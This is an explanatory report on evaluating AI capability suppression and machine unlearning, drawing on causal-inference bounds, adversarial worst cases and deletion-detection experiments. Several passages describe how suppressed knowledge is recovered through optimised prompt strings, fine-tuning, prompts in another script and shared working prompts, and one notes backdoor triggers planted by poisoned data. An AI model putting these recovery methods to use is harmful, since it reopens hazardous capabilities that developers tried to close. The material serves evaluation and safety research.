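# Judging whether an AI capability has been suppressed when single effects cannot be measured

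## Capability suppression and the effects that cannot be measured case by case

Capability suppression is any change a developer makes to an artificial intelligence (AI) model to try to stop it from showing a capability, whether or not the underlying knowledge is gone. Removal is a stronger result than suppression, because the knowledge or skill is no longer in the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. The capabilities that worry developers are mostly dual-use. Knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making biological weapons, and skill at securing computer systems overlaps with skill at breaking into them.

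The models are mostly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What such a model has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training of an existing model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database, because no one knows how to locate a self-contained piece of information among the weights and cut it out. Developers therefore have to work indirectly and judge the outcome indirectly.

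### How developers suppress a capability

Refusal training is the intervention that requires the fewest resources. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of dangerous requests being refused until it refuses similar requests. Other kinds of fine-tuning teach it to reply "I don't know" or give a false answer. All of these methods change what the model says. Roland and colleagues count refusal training among the methods that leave the capability intact, so anyone who finds the right prompt or fine-tunes the model again can still use it.

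Unlearning, in the broad sense now used in much of the literature, changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. The developer needs a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. The oldest method for language models is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text; gradient ascent reverses the procedure to raise the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it tends to ruin the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared methods on three models, and plain gradient ascent reduced the score for general usefulness to zero on all of them. Most developers therefore minimise L = L_forget + λ·L_retain, where the second term penalises damage to the retain set and λ sets its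 weight. Another family of methods acts on the model's internal activations instead of the loss on its answers, pushing them towards random values whenever the input contains hazardous text. In this report, "the original model" means the model before unlearning, and "the unlearned model" means the model after it.

Data filtering comes earlier. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data and trains a model on the rest. This requires a full training run. The developer must also decide where the subject ends, because a narrow filter lets relevant material through and a wide one leaves the model without a good deal of harmless knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study that tried to keep biology out of models trained on Wikipedia, compared a weak filter, which dropped only the articles classed as biology, with a strict one, which also dropped medicine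 and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

Removable modules are meant to get the effect of filtering without training a separate model for every use. For each sensitive domain, Roland and colleagues add a small block of weights to every layer of a network. A text on virology always updates the virology blocks but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so the blocks should hold most of what the model learns from such texts. Switching them off should then remove the capability, while a trusted laboratory can use the same model with them on.

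### The standard of true removal

The natural standard for unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. If the training set D consists of a forget set F and a retain set R containing everything else, the reference is trained on R alone, so F cannot have influenced its weights. Because training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of the data), the same procedure can produce different models, so the formal definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of models retrained on R. It is approximate if a stated measure of distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not meet the exact definition.

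A retrained reference is usually too expensive to build for a large model. Someone must also specify F before building it, which is difficult. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) describes a requester who wants a model to stop reproducing a song but cannot know which quotations and near-duplicates among trillions of tokens support that behaviour. Specifying F is even harder for a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of weapons chemistry, because no list of documents corresponds to that skill.

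### Why the single case stays hidden

A developer who keeps a copy of the original model can ask it and the unlearned model the same question and compare the answers. A doctor cannot do this with a drug, because a patient who has taken it can no longer be observed as they would have been without it. The developer can therefore observe part of the per-instance effect, meaning what the intervention changed for one fact, training example, prompt or user. What the change in the answer means remains hidden for four separate reasons.

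A model can answer a question wrongly and still retain the fact. Lizzo and Heck tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, which they had translated into several languages. A model passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between its answers and those of a model that never trained on the facts. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed on the same questions in Hindi script. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the gap, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5 per cent of a sample of the Hindi items. The experiment used one unlearning method and invented facts, and failing the test means only that the model retains a trace of something in the pool of questions. Still, anybody who had tested in English alone would have reported success. Conversely, a right answer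 obtained by a strong enough attack does not prove that the fact was in the weights. Some attacks adjust the numerical form of the prompt until the model gives the wanted answer, and Chen and colleagues found that such attacks can extract text the model had never seen.

The influence of a single training example can be smaller than the noise of training. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, defined that influence as the loss on a test item after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. They trained small image classifiers many times, with and without a given picture, and tested whether the difference could be distinguished from the variation between runs. On a set of 500 photographs, with fresh random starting weights for each run, the average p-value was 0.69. (A p-value is the probability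 of a difference at least this large if the picture had no effect.) With the starting weights fixed and only the order of the data varying, it was still 0.49. Influence was easier to detect on a simpler task, 150 handwritten digits of three kinds, where the average fell to 0.025 once the starting weights were fixed. These networks are tiny, and the results alone do not establish the same for language models, though a single document among billions would probably matter less than a single picture among 500. Nguyen and colleagues also found rare pairs of training and test items for which the influence was distinguishable from the noise.

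Repeating the training does not fully solve this problem. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data, notes that the usual methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not what an example did to the particular model on the developer's server. An average can also miss the effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) identify examples that greatly change the spread of outcomes across training runs without necessarily moving the mean. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) knew that examples were gone because they had retrained without them, yet the standard tests missed many of the deletions.

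Some leaks are too rare for a test to catch. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can draw a harmless answer many times and a dangerous one once. Methods that suppress outputs make unwanted text less likely, but Bogen and colleagues emphasise that these methods do not guarantee it will never appear. If a model gives a hazardous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no hazardous ones, while a service that handles a million such requests should expect around a hundred.

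Finally, nobody can see what a given user would have done with the other model, so the doctor's problem applies here in full. A developer can ask two models the same question, but a person who has spent a week planning something with the original model cannot repeat that week with the unlearned one as if she had learned nothing. With the unlearned model, she might have given up, or she might have found the same material in a library. Bogen and colleagues describe a general mismatch between models and the uses of their outputs: harmless-looking text can serve a bad end, and no change to the weights controls what a reader does next.

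No single remedy works for all these obstacles. More sampling will uncover rarer leaks but takes more computation. More failed attacks make a hidden fact less plausible, but no number of them can rule it out. An individual user's case cannot be repeated at all. For each obstacle, researchers rely instead on the average effect, which is the mean difference the intervention makes over a stated set of cases, and on other evidence about groups.

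### Four things that "it works" can mean

A developer who reports that suppression worked may be making any of four claims.

1. The ordinary-test claim: the model no longer shows the capability on ordinary tests.
2. The recovery claim: nobody can bring the capability back within a stated effort.
3. The retraining claim: the model behaves as if it had never trained on the data.
4. The harm claim: less harm results in the world.

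Showing that a capability is suppressed under ordinary testing requires only a set of questions and the model's scores on them before and after the intervention. For hazardous knowledge, the usual set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for such knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Checking the recovery claim requires a recovery test, which is an attempt, usually by further training, to bring back a suppressed capability and learn whether it was ever removed. The test matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppression during training, uses the term tamper resistance for how well the effect of unlearning persists under such an attack. What the claim means depends largely on the effort specified in the words "within a stated effort".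 Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each of their larger models on 512 passages from the forbidden domain, about half a million tokens, and used the result to judge whether a capability was truly removed or merely suppressed. They add that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect partial recovery even from a model trained on filtered data, because a model can learn a subject it never knew. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it out while the weights stay fixed, and accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. The same unlearned model can therefore count as "erased" by one paper's standard and "suppressed" by the other's, without any disagreement about the facts.

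For the retraining claim, a researcher has to compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference, or with a defensible substitute. One common comparison is the membership test, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The retraining claim requires more evidence than the ordinary-test claim, but meeting it does not guarantee that the model will pass an ordinary test. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's own photographs. A model can therefore satisfy the retraining claim perfectly and fail an ordinary test. Conversely, a model that refuses every question on a subject passes the ordinary test but behaves quite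 unlike a retrained model, which would get some of the answers partly right.

The harm claim requires evidence about people, and none of the other claims implies it. It can also be true even if the retraining claim is false. If refusals stop everyone who would have misused the model, harm falls even if the capability remains in the weights.

### Whether suppression is enough

Much of the dispute over unlearning comes from treating these claims as one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that the term should be used only for the retraining claim. They say that most of what is called unlearning is control of outputs, and that researchers support the label with tests that reward a model for failing to answer.

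The central argument of Yoon and colleagues concerns what they call derived capabilities, skills that come from the forget set and reach beyond its examples. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model produced, without permission, and the new model becomes better at mathematics generally. Later the company has to unlearn the solutions. The model could pass a test that repeats the original questions merely by declining to answer them. But if a reference model retrained without the solutions is worse at mathematics as a result, then a model that is truly indistinguishable from it must be worse too, including on problems that appear nowhere in the forget set. A method that keeps the improvement may be useful, but by this definition it has not unlearned the data. If the reference has the skill from other sources, however, unlearning should leave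 it alone. Poisoned training data are a less contestable example. An attacker who plants examples to create a hidden trigger does not care whether the model memorises them, and Yoon and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour.

The argument is hard to fault if one accepts its definition, so critics dispute the definition. One objection is that in many deployments the danger is that the model will reveal information, and a model that reliably doesn't answer avoids this. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often a sufficient goal, but say it differs from removing the data's influence. Another objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request. They reply that researchers should then name the substitute they used or make a weaker claim. A third is that the retrained model may be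 a poor standard, since it can invent answers where it lacks evidence and can still give the "forgotten" answer if the fact also appears in permitted data. They accept both points and reply that removing the data's influence was never supposed to prevent either. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each qualified use of it came with its own guarantee and baseline.

*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods into those meant to remove knowledge and those meant only to suppress it. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and related methods, though meant to remove knowledge, in practice suppress it. In one experiment they review, an attacker without access to the weights recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings of characters to the prompts. Stronger evidence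 comes from comparing how an unlearned model internally represents text it was meant to forget, text it was meant to retain, and text of the same kind that it had never seen. If forgetting had worked, the forgotten text should look like the unseen text. Instead, the retained and unseen text lay close together, and the forgotten text lay far from both. The model still recognised the material, and that recognition triggered responses that made it appear ignorant. The evidence covers one family of methods, and part of it comes from experiments on invented facts, so it does not prove that removal is impossible. Ren and colleagues also report no theory that guarantees removal.

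Data-protection law may still require removal. But they suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for applications concerned with harmful knowledge, so long as the model does not reproduce the material under the expected conditions of use. Whether that is right depends largely on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and decide who may fine-tune it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do neither, and "expected conditions of use" has no clear meaning. The recovery claim then becomes the one to test.

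The retraining claim is rigorous, but it fits deletion requests better than it fits dangerous capabilities. A person who withdraws consent cares about particular records, while a developer worried about chemical weapons cares about the skill, wherever the model learned it. If a model could piece that skill together from permitted textbooks, exact unlearning of the forbidden papers would not reduce the danger.

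## What an average effect shows and what it leaves unknown

Statisticians worked on the problem of the missing comparison long before language models existed. They describe each person as having two potential outcomes, one for each treatment she might receive. Here the treatments are the original model and the suppressed model. Let Y0 be 1 if a user would succeed at some dangerous task with the original model and 0 if she would fail, and let Y1 be the same for the suppressed model. Her individual effect is Y1 − Y0. It is −1 if suppression stops her, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 in the unusual case that she would fail with the original model but succeed with the suppressed one. Since she works with only one of the models, we observe only one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

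Holland describes two ways around this problem. The first is to assume that the thing under study is stable enough to test twice. You can find out whether a switch controls the light in a room by flicking it and looking, as long as the room behaves the same from one minute to the next and the first test doesn't affect the second. A language model with fixed weights meets these assumptions fairly well, because answering a question does not change the weights. A human user does not meet them, because she remembers what the first model taught her. Holland would trust the switch test less if the light had been going on and off by itself. A model's random choice of words makes a single test less reliable in a similar way, so a developer needs several answers from each model.

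The other way is statistical. Instead of measuring the effect on a single user, the researcher estimates the average effect over a population, E(Y1 − Y0), where E stands for the mean. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so E(Y1 − Y0) = E(Y1) − E(Y0). People who use the suppressed model can therefore provide information about E(Y1), and other people who use the original can provide it about E(Y0).

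The success rate among people who happen to use the suppressed model is the mean of Y1 over those people only, which may differ from the mean of Y1 over everybody. If skilled chemists avoid the suppressed model, its remaining users will do badly whether or not the suppression worked. Random assignment solves this problem by making who gets which model independent of both Y0 and Y1. Each group's mean then estimates the mean for the whole population, and the difference between the two groups' means estimates the average effect.

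### What the average leaves open

In a hypothetical trial, 500 people attempt the task with the original model and 500 with the suppressed one. 100 people succeed with the original model (20 per cent) and 60 with the suppressed one (12 per cent). The average effect is a fall of 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 12.5 points. With 50,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to less than half a point either side of 8.

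Now suppose the trial is so large that nobody doubts the two rates. How many users did suppression stop? It is tempting to answer 8 per cent, but that is only the smallest answer that the rates allow. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, set out the reasoning for medical trials, and it carries over directly. There are four types of user: those who would succeed with both models, those whom suppression stops, those whom it newly enables, and those who would fail with both. Call the share who would succeed with both t. Everyone who succeeds with the original model either belongs to that share or is stopped by suppression, and everyone who succeeds with the suppressed model either belongs to it or is newly enabled. Therefore:

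- stopped = 0.20 − t
- newly enabled = 0.12 − t
- fail with both = 0.68 + t

The trial fixes everything except t, which is limited by a general rule about joint probabilities called the Fréchet inequality. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Both cannot happen more often than the rarer one does, and if a and b add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.12, t can be anything from 0 to 0.12. The share stopped is therefore between 8 and 20 per cent, and the share newly enabled is between 0 and 12 per cent. The average effect establishes only that the first share is 8 points larger than the second.

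Each row below would produce exactly the same trial result (figures are percentages of all users).

| Relation between the two outcomes | Succeed with both | Stopped | Newly enabled | Fail with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who succeeds with the suppressed model would succeed with the original | 12 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Strong positive association (odds ratio of 10) | 7.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 75.5 |
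| No association | 2.4 | 17.6 | 9.6 | 70.4 |
| Nobody would succeed with both | 0 | 20 | 12 | 68 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, since a user skilled enough to succeed with one model would often succeed with the other. The row with no association is only slightly more plausible. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, call independence between the two outcomes almost always unrealistic. They propose that researchers vary the assumed strength of the association and report how the result changes. The second row applies the simplest version of that idea by assuming an odds ratio of 10, which means that the odds of succeeding with the suppressed model are ten times as high among people who would succeed with the original as among people who would not. The choice of 10 is arbitrary, and no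 amount of trial data on these two rates could confirm it.

If we assume that suppression never enables anybody, the top row holds and the share stopped is exactly 8 per cent. *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) describes the corresponding assumption in economics, that a programme leaves no participant worse off, as widely used in research on welfare policy and medical treatments. For suppression, the assumption is plausible but not certain. A user might waste a week on confident but wrong instructions from the original model, whereas if the suppressed model refused, she might turn to a textbook with the right ones.

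Zhang and Richardson trace work on such bounds to Robins and Greenland in 1989 and to Tian and Pearl in 2000, and credit Fan and Park, in 2010, with limits on the whole distribution of individual effects. Fan and Park's limits can be too wide when outcomes have more than two grades. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) works through a case with three grades, such as failure, partial success and full success. In that case the treatment must move between 20 and 50 per cent of people from the top grade to the bottom, but Fan and Park's formula gives a lower limit of zero, so a researcher who relied on it would miss a large effect that the data establish.

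The effect on a single user is even harder to determine. Zhang and Richardson look for a range that would contain the individual effect for at least 95 per cent of people, whatever the hidden mix of types. If both success rates lie between 5 and 95 per cent, the only such range runs from −1 to +1, which includes every possible value. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing outcome, not the sample size.

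We can infer more about individual effects from the average when success is rare, as one hopes it is for seriously dangerous tasks. Suppose 3 per cent of users succeed with the original model and 1 per cent with the suppressed one. Suppression then cuts the number of successes by two-thirds, but it changes the outcome for at most 4 per cent of users, which is the figure if no user would succeed with both models. The bounds are also narrow when the suppressed model is nearly useless for the task. If the success rates were 20 and 1 per cent, suppression would stop between 19 and 20 per cent of users from succeeding, and if the second rate were zero, it would stop exactly 20 per cent.

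Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that information about the users can also narrow the range. The method is to calculate the limits separately for each kind of user and then average them. Suppose one-fifth of the people in the invented trial are trained biologists, of whom 80 per cent succeed with the original model and 40 per cent with the suppressed one. The other four-fifths are novices, whose success rate is 5 per cent with each model. The overall rates are still 20 and 12 per cent, but at least 20 per cent of the biologists must now succeed with both models, because 80 and 40 add up to 120. The upper limit on the share stopped falls from 20 to 16 per cent of all users, and the upper limit on the share newly enabled falls from 12 to 8 per cent.

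Kallus is mainly concerned with changes that appear to do nothing. If half of a website's users click a link under the old design and half click it under the new one, the average effect is zero. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked and led everyone else to click. A suppression method with an average effect of zero may likewise have stopped some people and enabled as many others, so a null result does not show that the method affected nobody.

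### Acting without knowing who was helped

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that a doctor does not need to know which patients a treatment helped. In their example, 49 per cent of patients recover with the treatment and 21 per cent recover without it. The share who benefit could be anything from 28 to 49 per cent, and the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 21 per cent. Whatever the true shares are, the doctor should treat everyone, because 49 per cent will then recover and no other policy based on the same information can do better. If she can distinguish kinds of patient, she should treat the kinds for whom the average effect is positive. Any rule that departs from this, for example by giving extra weight to patients who might be harmed, leads to fewer recoveries, and Dawid and Senn doubt that such a rule could be called ethical.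 They also doubt that the outcome a patient would have had under the other choice really exists, but the argument about recoveries does not depend on that.

Public health uses the same reasoning. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* discusses a trial of screening for colorectal cancer in which assignment to screening lowered the risk of cancer by about 0.2 percentage points. Some people assigned to screening did not attend, so the effect of being screened could be larger. According to the analysis, screening everyone would have lowered the risk by at most 0.6 percentage points. Although nobody can identify a person whose cancer was prevented, a health service can still use these numbers to decide whether screening is worth its cost.

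Judea Pearl and his colleagues, whose proposals Dawid and Senn criticise, hold that the unseen outcome matters. In their view, a patient who dies of the treatment but would have recovered without it has suffered a harm that a count of recoveries does not record. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) shows how this view fits ordinary decision theory. A patient who cares only about her actual outcome picks the treatment with the best expected outcome. If she also cares about what would have happened otherwise, she can still maximise an expected value, but the calculation requires the probability of each type of patient, which a trial usually does not determine.

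The dispute is less troubling for dangerous capabilities than for drugs. A treatment that kills a patient who would have lived wrongs that patient, even if someone else recovers because of it. When suppression enables one misuser and stops two others, the people at risk are third parties, who have reason to care about the total amount of misuse. If successes are equally harmful, a fall from 20 to 12 in every hundred benefits them, even in the bottom row of the table. If the newly enabled users are more dangerous than those suppression stopped, the average should weight each success by the harm it does. The share newly enabled would matter separately only to someone who blames a developer more for enabling a misuser than for failing to stop one.

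Deletion requests are different, because a person who wants her own record removed gains nothing from learning that the average record has lost its influence. Holland gives the example of a state education director choosing a reading programme for all first-graders, who wants to know the average effect. But if effects vary widely and the concern is one particular child, the average may be irrelevant, however carefully it was estimated.

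### Carrying an average beyond the test

Dawid and Senn assume that the patients in the data resemble the patient who needs a decision. A developer who applies a test average to the world outside the test makes a similar assumption, which holds only under three conditions.

For the comparison to be sound, the two groups must not differ in anything that affects the outcome except the model they use. A developer who compares misuse before and after suppressing a capability may see a fall because the most determined users have moved to another company's model. Comparisons of models without any people can go wrong in the same way if the suppressed model also had less training or a different retain set. Kallus notes that potential outcomes also rely on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's result, which fails if participants share answers.

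The measure also has to track the model's ability to do harm. In the invented trial, success at the task was given. In practice, the developer records something easier, such as a score on multiple-choice questions, and hopes that it rises and falls with that ability. A model that has learned to pick wrong letters will show a large average effect on the score, but it may be almost as useful as before to someone planning an attack.

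Finally, the people and test items must represent those to which the developer wants to apply the result. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts every patient's risk by a quarter. The average risk in the trial falls from 8 to 6 per cent, so doctors must treat 50 people to prevent one bad outcome. They need to treat only 20 among the quarter of patients at high risk, but 100 among the typical patients. A hospital that admits only typical patients would therefore get half the benefit that the trial's average suggests. An average over test questions also depends on which questions are included, and questions drawn from the forget set may be a very unrepresentative sample of what a model knows.

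In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning results on the forget set carry over to other text derived from it. They reasoned that if a model learned something from the forget set beyond its exact sentences, a test of whether unlearning removed that knowledge should give similar results on both. They built surrogate sets of about 100 derived sentences each. To find candidates, they fine-tuned the original model on the forget set and looked for sentences that became more probable, which suggests that the model had learned something relevant to them. They then had the model rephrase these sentences repeatedly, steering towards versions whose internal representations were far from those of the forget set. They kept only sentences that were fluent, had gained enough probability and were distant enough.

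Jia and colleagues used three models of seven to eight billion weights (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr) and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments, and the biology texts that accompany WMDP. They unlearned each set from each model by two methods, which made 18 unlearned models. One method trains the model to treat the forget set as examples of bad output, and the other scrambles the model's internal activations on such text. They scored every model with seven measures of forgetting. Some measures, including three membership scores, are based on the probability the model gives to a sentence. Others try to recover the sentence by optimising a prompt, partly reversing the unlearning, or reading a prediction from a middle layer.

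That gives 126 comparisons between a surrogate set and its forget set. Jia and colleagues counted a comparison as inconsistent if the two average scores differed by more than half a pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the two sets). By that rule, 61.1 per cent were inconsistent, and no measure was consistent in every setting. Many of the inconsistent comparisons involved the novel, where 38 of 42 were inconsistent. In most of those, the surrogate sentences looked less forgotten than the novel itself, which is the worrying direction.

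The results for hazardous biology are more mixed. Of the 42 comparisons, 22 were inconsistent, and in seven of those the surrogate text looked *more* forgotten than the forget set. One membership score, which adjusts for how easily a sentence can be compressed, gave this result for all six models. Results from the measure that partly reverses the unlearning ranged from 4.1 standard deviations in one direction to 3.4 in the other. These results show that an average over the forget set is a poor guide to the average over related text, and that the error can go in either direction. We therefore cannot conclude that unlearning biology texts always leaves the surrounding knowledge intact.

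Jia and colleagues deliberately searched for sentences far from the forget set, so their figure of 61.1 per cent is not an error rate for unlearning tests in general. When they relaxed the required distance for Llama 3, the differences shrank, some almost to zero. They had no retrained reference, so some of the surviving knowledge may come from permitted data. Their check on whether the surrogate text belongs to the subject of the novel gave uneven results. By the words used, 87 per cent of the sentences fell within the novel's five largest topics, but a method based on a language model classed 63 per cent as outliers. When they ran that method on the novel and the other books together, 90 per cent landed in clusters dominated by the novel. They present the procedure as a way to falsify a measure, which takes only one counterexample. A measure that passes may still be unsound.

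### Prompts that an adversary chooses

Jia and colleagues considered the objection that their results reveal bad unlearning methods rather than bad measures. They answer that a measure meant for safety or copyright should still report the worst performance across the forget set and related data. The worst case matters for safety because an attacker does not draw prompts at random from the tester's list.

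Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts on an unlearned model, and 998 never produce a hazardous answer while two always do. The average leak rate is 0.2 per cent. This accurately predicts how often users will get a hazardous answer if they pick prompts from the list at random, but an attacker who knows one of the two bad prompts will succeed every time. The tester reports a weighted sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that prompt i draws a hazardous answer and wᵢ is the weight the tester gives it, here 1/1,000. The attacker instead puts all the weight on the prompt with the largest pᵢ she can find.

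A low average limits how many bad prompts the tester's list can contain. If the average leak rate is 0.2 per cent, at most 0.4 per cent of the prompts can leak half the time or more. But those few can still leak badly, and attackers can search for them. If 0.2 per cent of a large pool of prompts work, someone who tries 1,000 at random has about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. Methods that optimise the prompt should do better than random guessing. The average sets no limit on prompts outside the list, and Lizzo and Heck's model, which passed in English but failed in Hindi script, shows that such prompts can be easy to find.

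Averages can still be evidence about attackers, but the tester has to average over the attackers themselves. If she randomly assigns people to the original or the suppressed model and lets them choose their own prompts, the difference in their success rates measures how well suppression works against people trying to get around it. The result holds only for attackers who work separately and have the same skill, time and tools as those in the trial. After release, one person can post a working prompt, and thousands of users who would have failed on their own can succeed by copying it.

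## Deleted training examples: detection one at a time and in groups

A developer who tests an unlearned model usually doesn't know whether the unlearning worked or whether the test could have detected a failure. Luo and colleagues removed the first uncertainty by retraining. They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, leaving out one chosen photograph at a time, so any deletion that their tests missed was a failure of the tests. Every model started from a network already trained on a large general picture collection, so the deletions were exact only for the later training. On average, a membership test separated models trained with and without a photograph better than chance. But when the researchers limited the test's false alarm rate for each photograph, it missed many deletions.

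Some of the missed deletions had left traces that the test did not measure. For each pet photograph, Luo and colleagues recorded the internal responses to it of 24 models that had trained on it, set an alarm threshold with 25 more such models, and counted false alarms on another 50. They then checked whether the one model trained without the photograph set off the alarm. They did not detect the deletion of an English cocker spaniel photograph when they used only the 36 directions of internal activity that feed the final classification. They detected it with 256 directions, with two false alarms in 50, but with 384 or more the false alarms exceeded the 5 per cent limit. They missed the deletion of an American bulldog photograph at every setting. For about 7.8 per cent of the photographs, as for the spaniel, the deletion became detectable only beyond the first 36 directions. Each photograph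 had only one model trained without it, so these results do not show how often the test would detect the same deletion if the training were repeated.

### Coverage: recognising every deletion

To get such rates, Luo and colleagues switched to a task small enough to retrain the model many times. A tiny network learns to produce combinations of a colour and a shape, each equally often. The task uses 4, 8 or 16 colours and the same number of shapes, which gives 16, 64 or 256 combinations. Each deletion request is for one combination, such as the red circle. The detector draws samples from the edited model and reports a deletion if the red circle appears too rarely. With 256 combinations it draws 1,020 samples, so a combination that is still in the training data should appear about four times.

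The measure of success is coverage, the share of targets that meet two conditions. Let TPRᵢ be the rate at which the detector reports target i as deleted after a request to delete i, and let FPRⱼᵢ be the rate at which it reports i as deleted after a request to delete some other target j. Target i is covered if TPRᵢ ≥ 0.90 and FPRⱼᵢ ≤ 0.05 for every j ≠ i. The second condition is strict because, with 256 targets, a target is uncovered if the detector too often confuses it with even one of the other 255.

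The table gives coverage for some of the 20 configurations in the main comparison and has two more columns for the largest task. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Coverage, 16 targets | Coverage, 64 targets | Coverage, 256 targets | Mean detection, 256 targets | Worst false-alarm rate, 256 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the target | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.90 | 4.04 |
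| Further training on the retain set | 52.08 | 0 | 0 | 12.10 | 4.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training (NegGrad+) | 60.42 | 2.08 | 16.54 | 100 | 15.27 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) with retain-set training | 97.92 | 21.35 | 2.47 | 100 | 20.31 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing the retained probabilities | 89.58 | 29.17 | 3.26 | 100 | 20.48 |

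NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten item relative to the original model. The best approximate result falls from 97.92 per cent to 29.17 per cent and then 16.54 per cent as the task grows, and a different method produces the best result at each size.

Gradient ascent shows most clearly why detection should not be reported alone. It drives the requested combination's probability almost to zero, so the detector reports the deletion every time. But it also disturbs combinations that should have stayed equally likely. As a result, for every target, there is at least one request to delete a different combination after which the detector gives too many false alarms. In two other configurations, combinations that shared the target's colour or shape were 11.8 per cent of the alternatives but produced more than three-quarters of the false alarms. A developer who deletes one document and tests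 only that document would miss this kind of damage to similar ones.

The coverage figures are low partly because the methods did so little editing. The paper's abstract states that only retraining covers all the targets, but its results section reports that five of 28 configurations covered all 256. Each of those five made 800 updates to the weights, while the usual number in the table is 80. Retraining on this task also took 800, so the five configurations saved no updates.

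Coverage also depends heavily on the detector. In a supplementary comparison with 256 targets, Luo and colleagues drew 1,530 samples and counted a combination as deleted only if it never appeared. The last three methods in the table then reached 97.8 to 99.6 per cent coverage. But they also distorted the probabilities of the retained combinations by 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for retraining. A model can therefore pass almost every deletion check and still differ measurably from the retrained reference.

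### How much the evaluator must observe

Detectors can also miss real deletions if they record the wrong information. Luo and colleagues gave several detectors the same samples from retrained models. Detectors that counted each combination of colour and shape covered every target, but those that only counted colours and shapes separately covered none, because deleting a red triangle lowers the count of red things just as deleting a red circle does.

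They turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose an evaluator reduces everything it observes about a deletion to d numbers, and scores each of n targets with a weighted sum of those numbers. Scale each target's score so that it is at least 1 when that target is the one deleted, and require it to stay between −ρ and ρ when any other target is deleted. Arranged in an n × n table, the scores are large on the diagonal and small elsewhere. Since every score comes from the same d numbers, the table can have at most d independent columns, and a table with few independent columns cannot look like that. The result is

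d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²),

and, if ρ is at least 1/√n and below ½,

d ≥ c · log n / (ρ² log(1/ρ)),

where c is a fixed positive constant. If the evaluator tolerates no response at all to the wrong deletion (ρ = 0), it needs one dimension per target.

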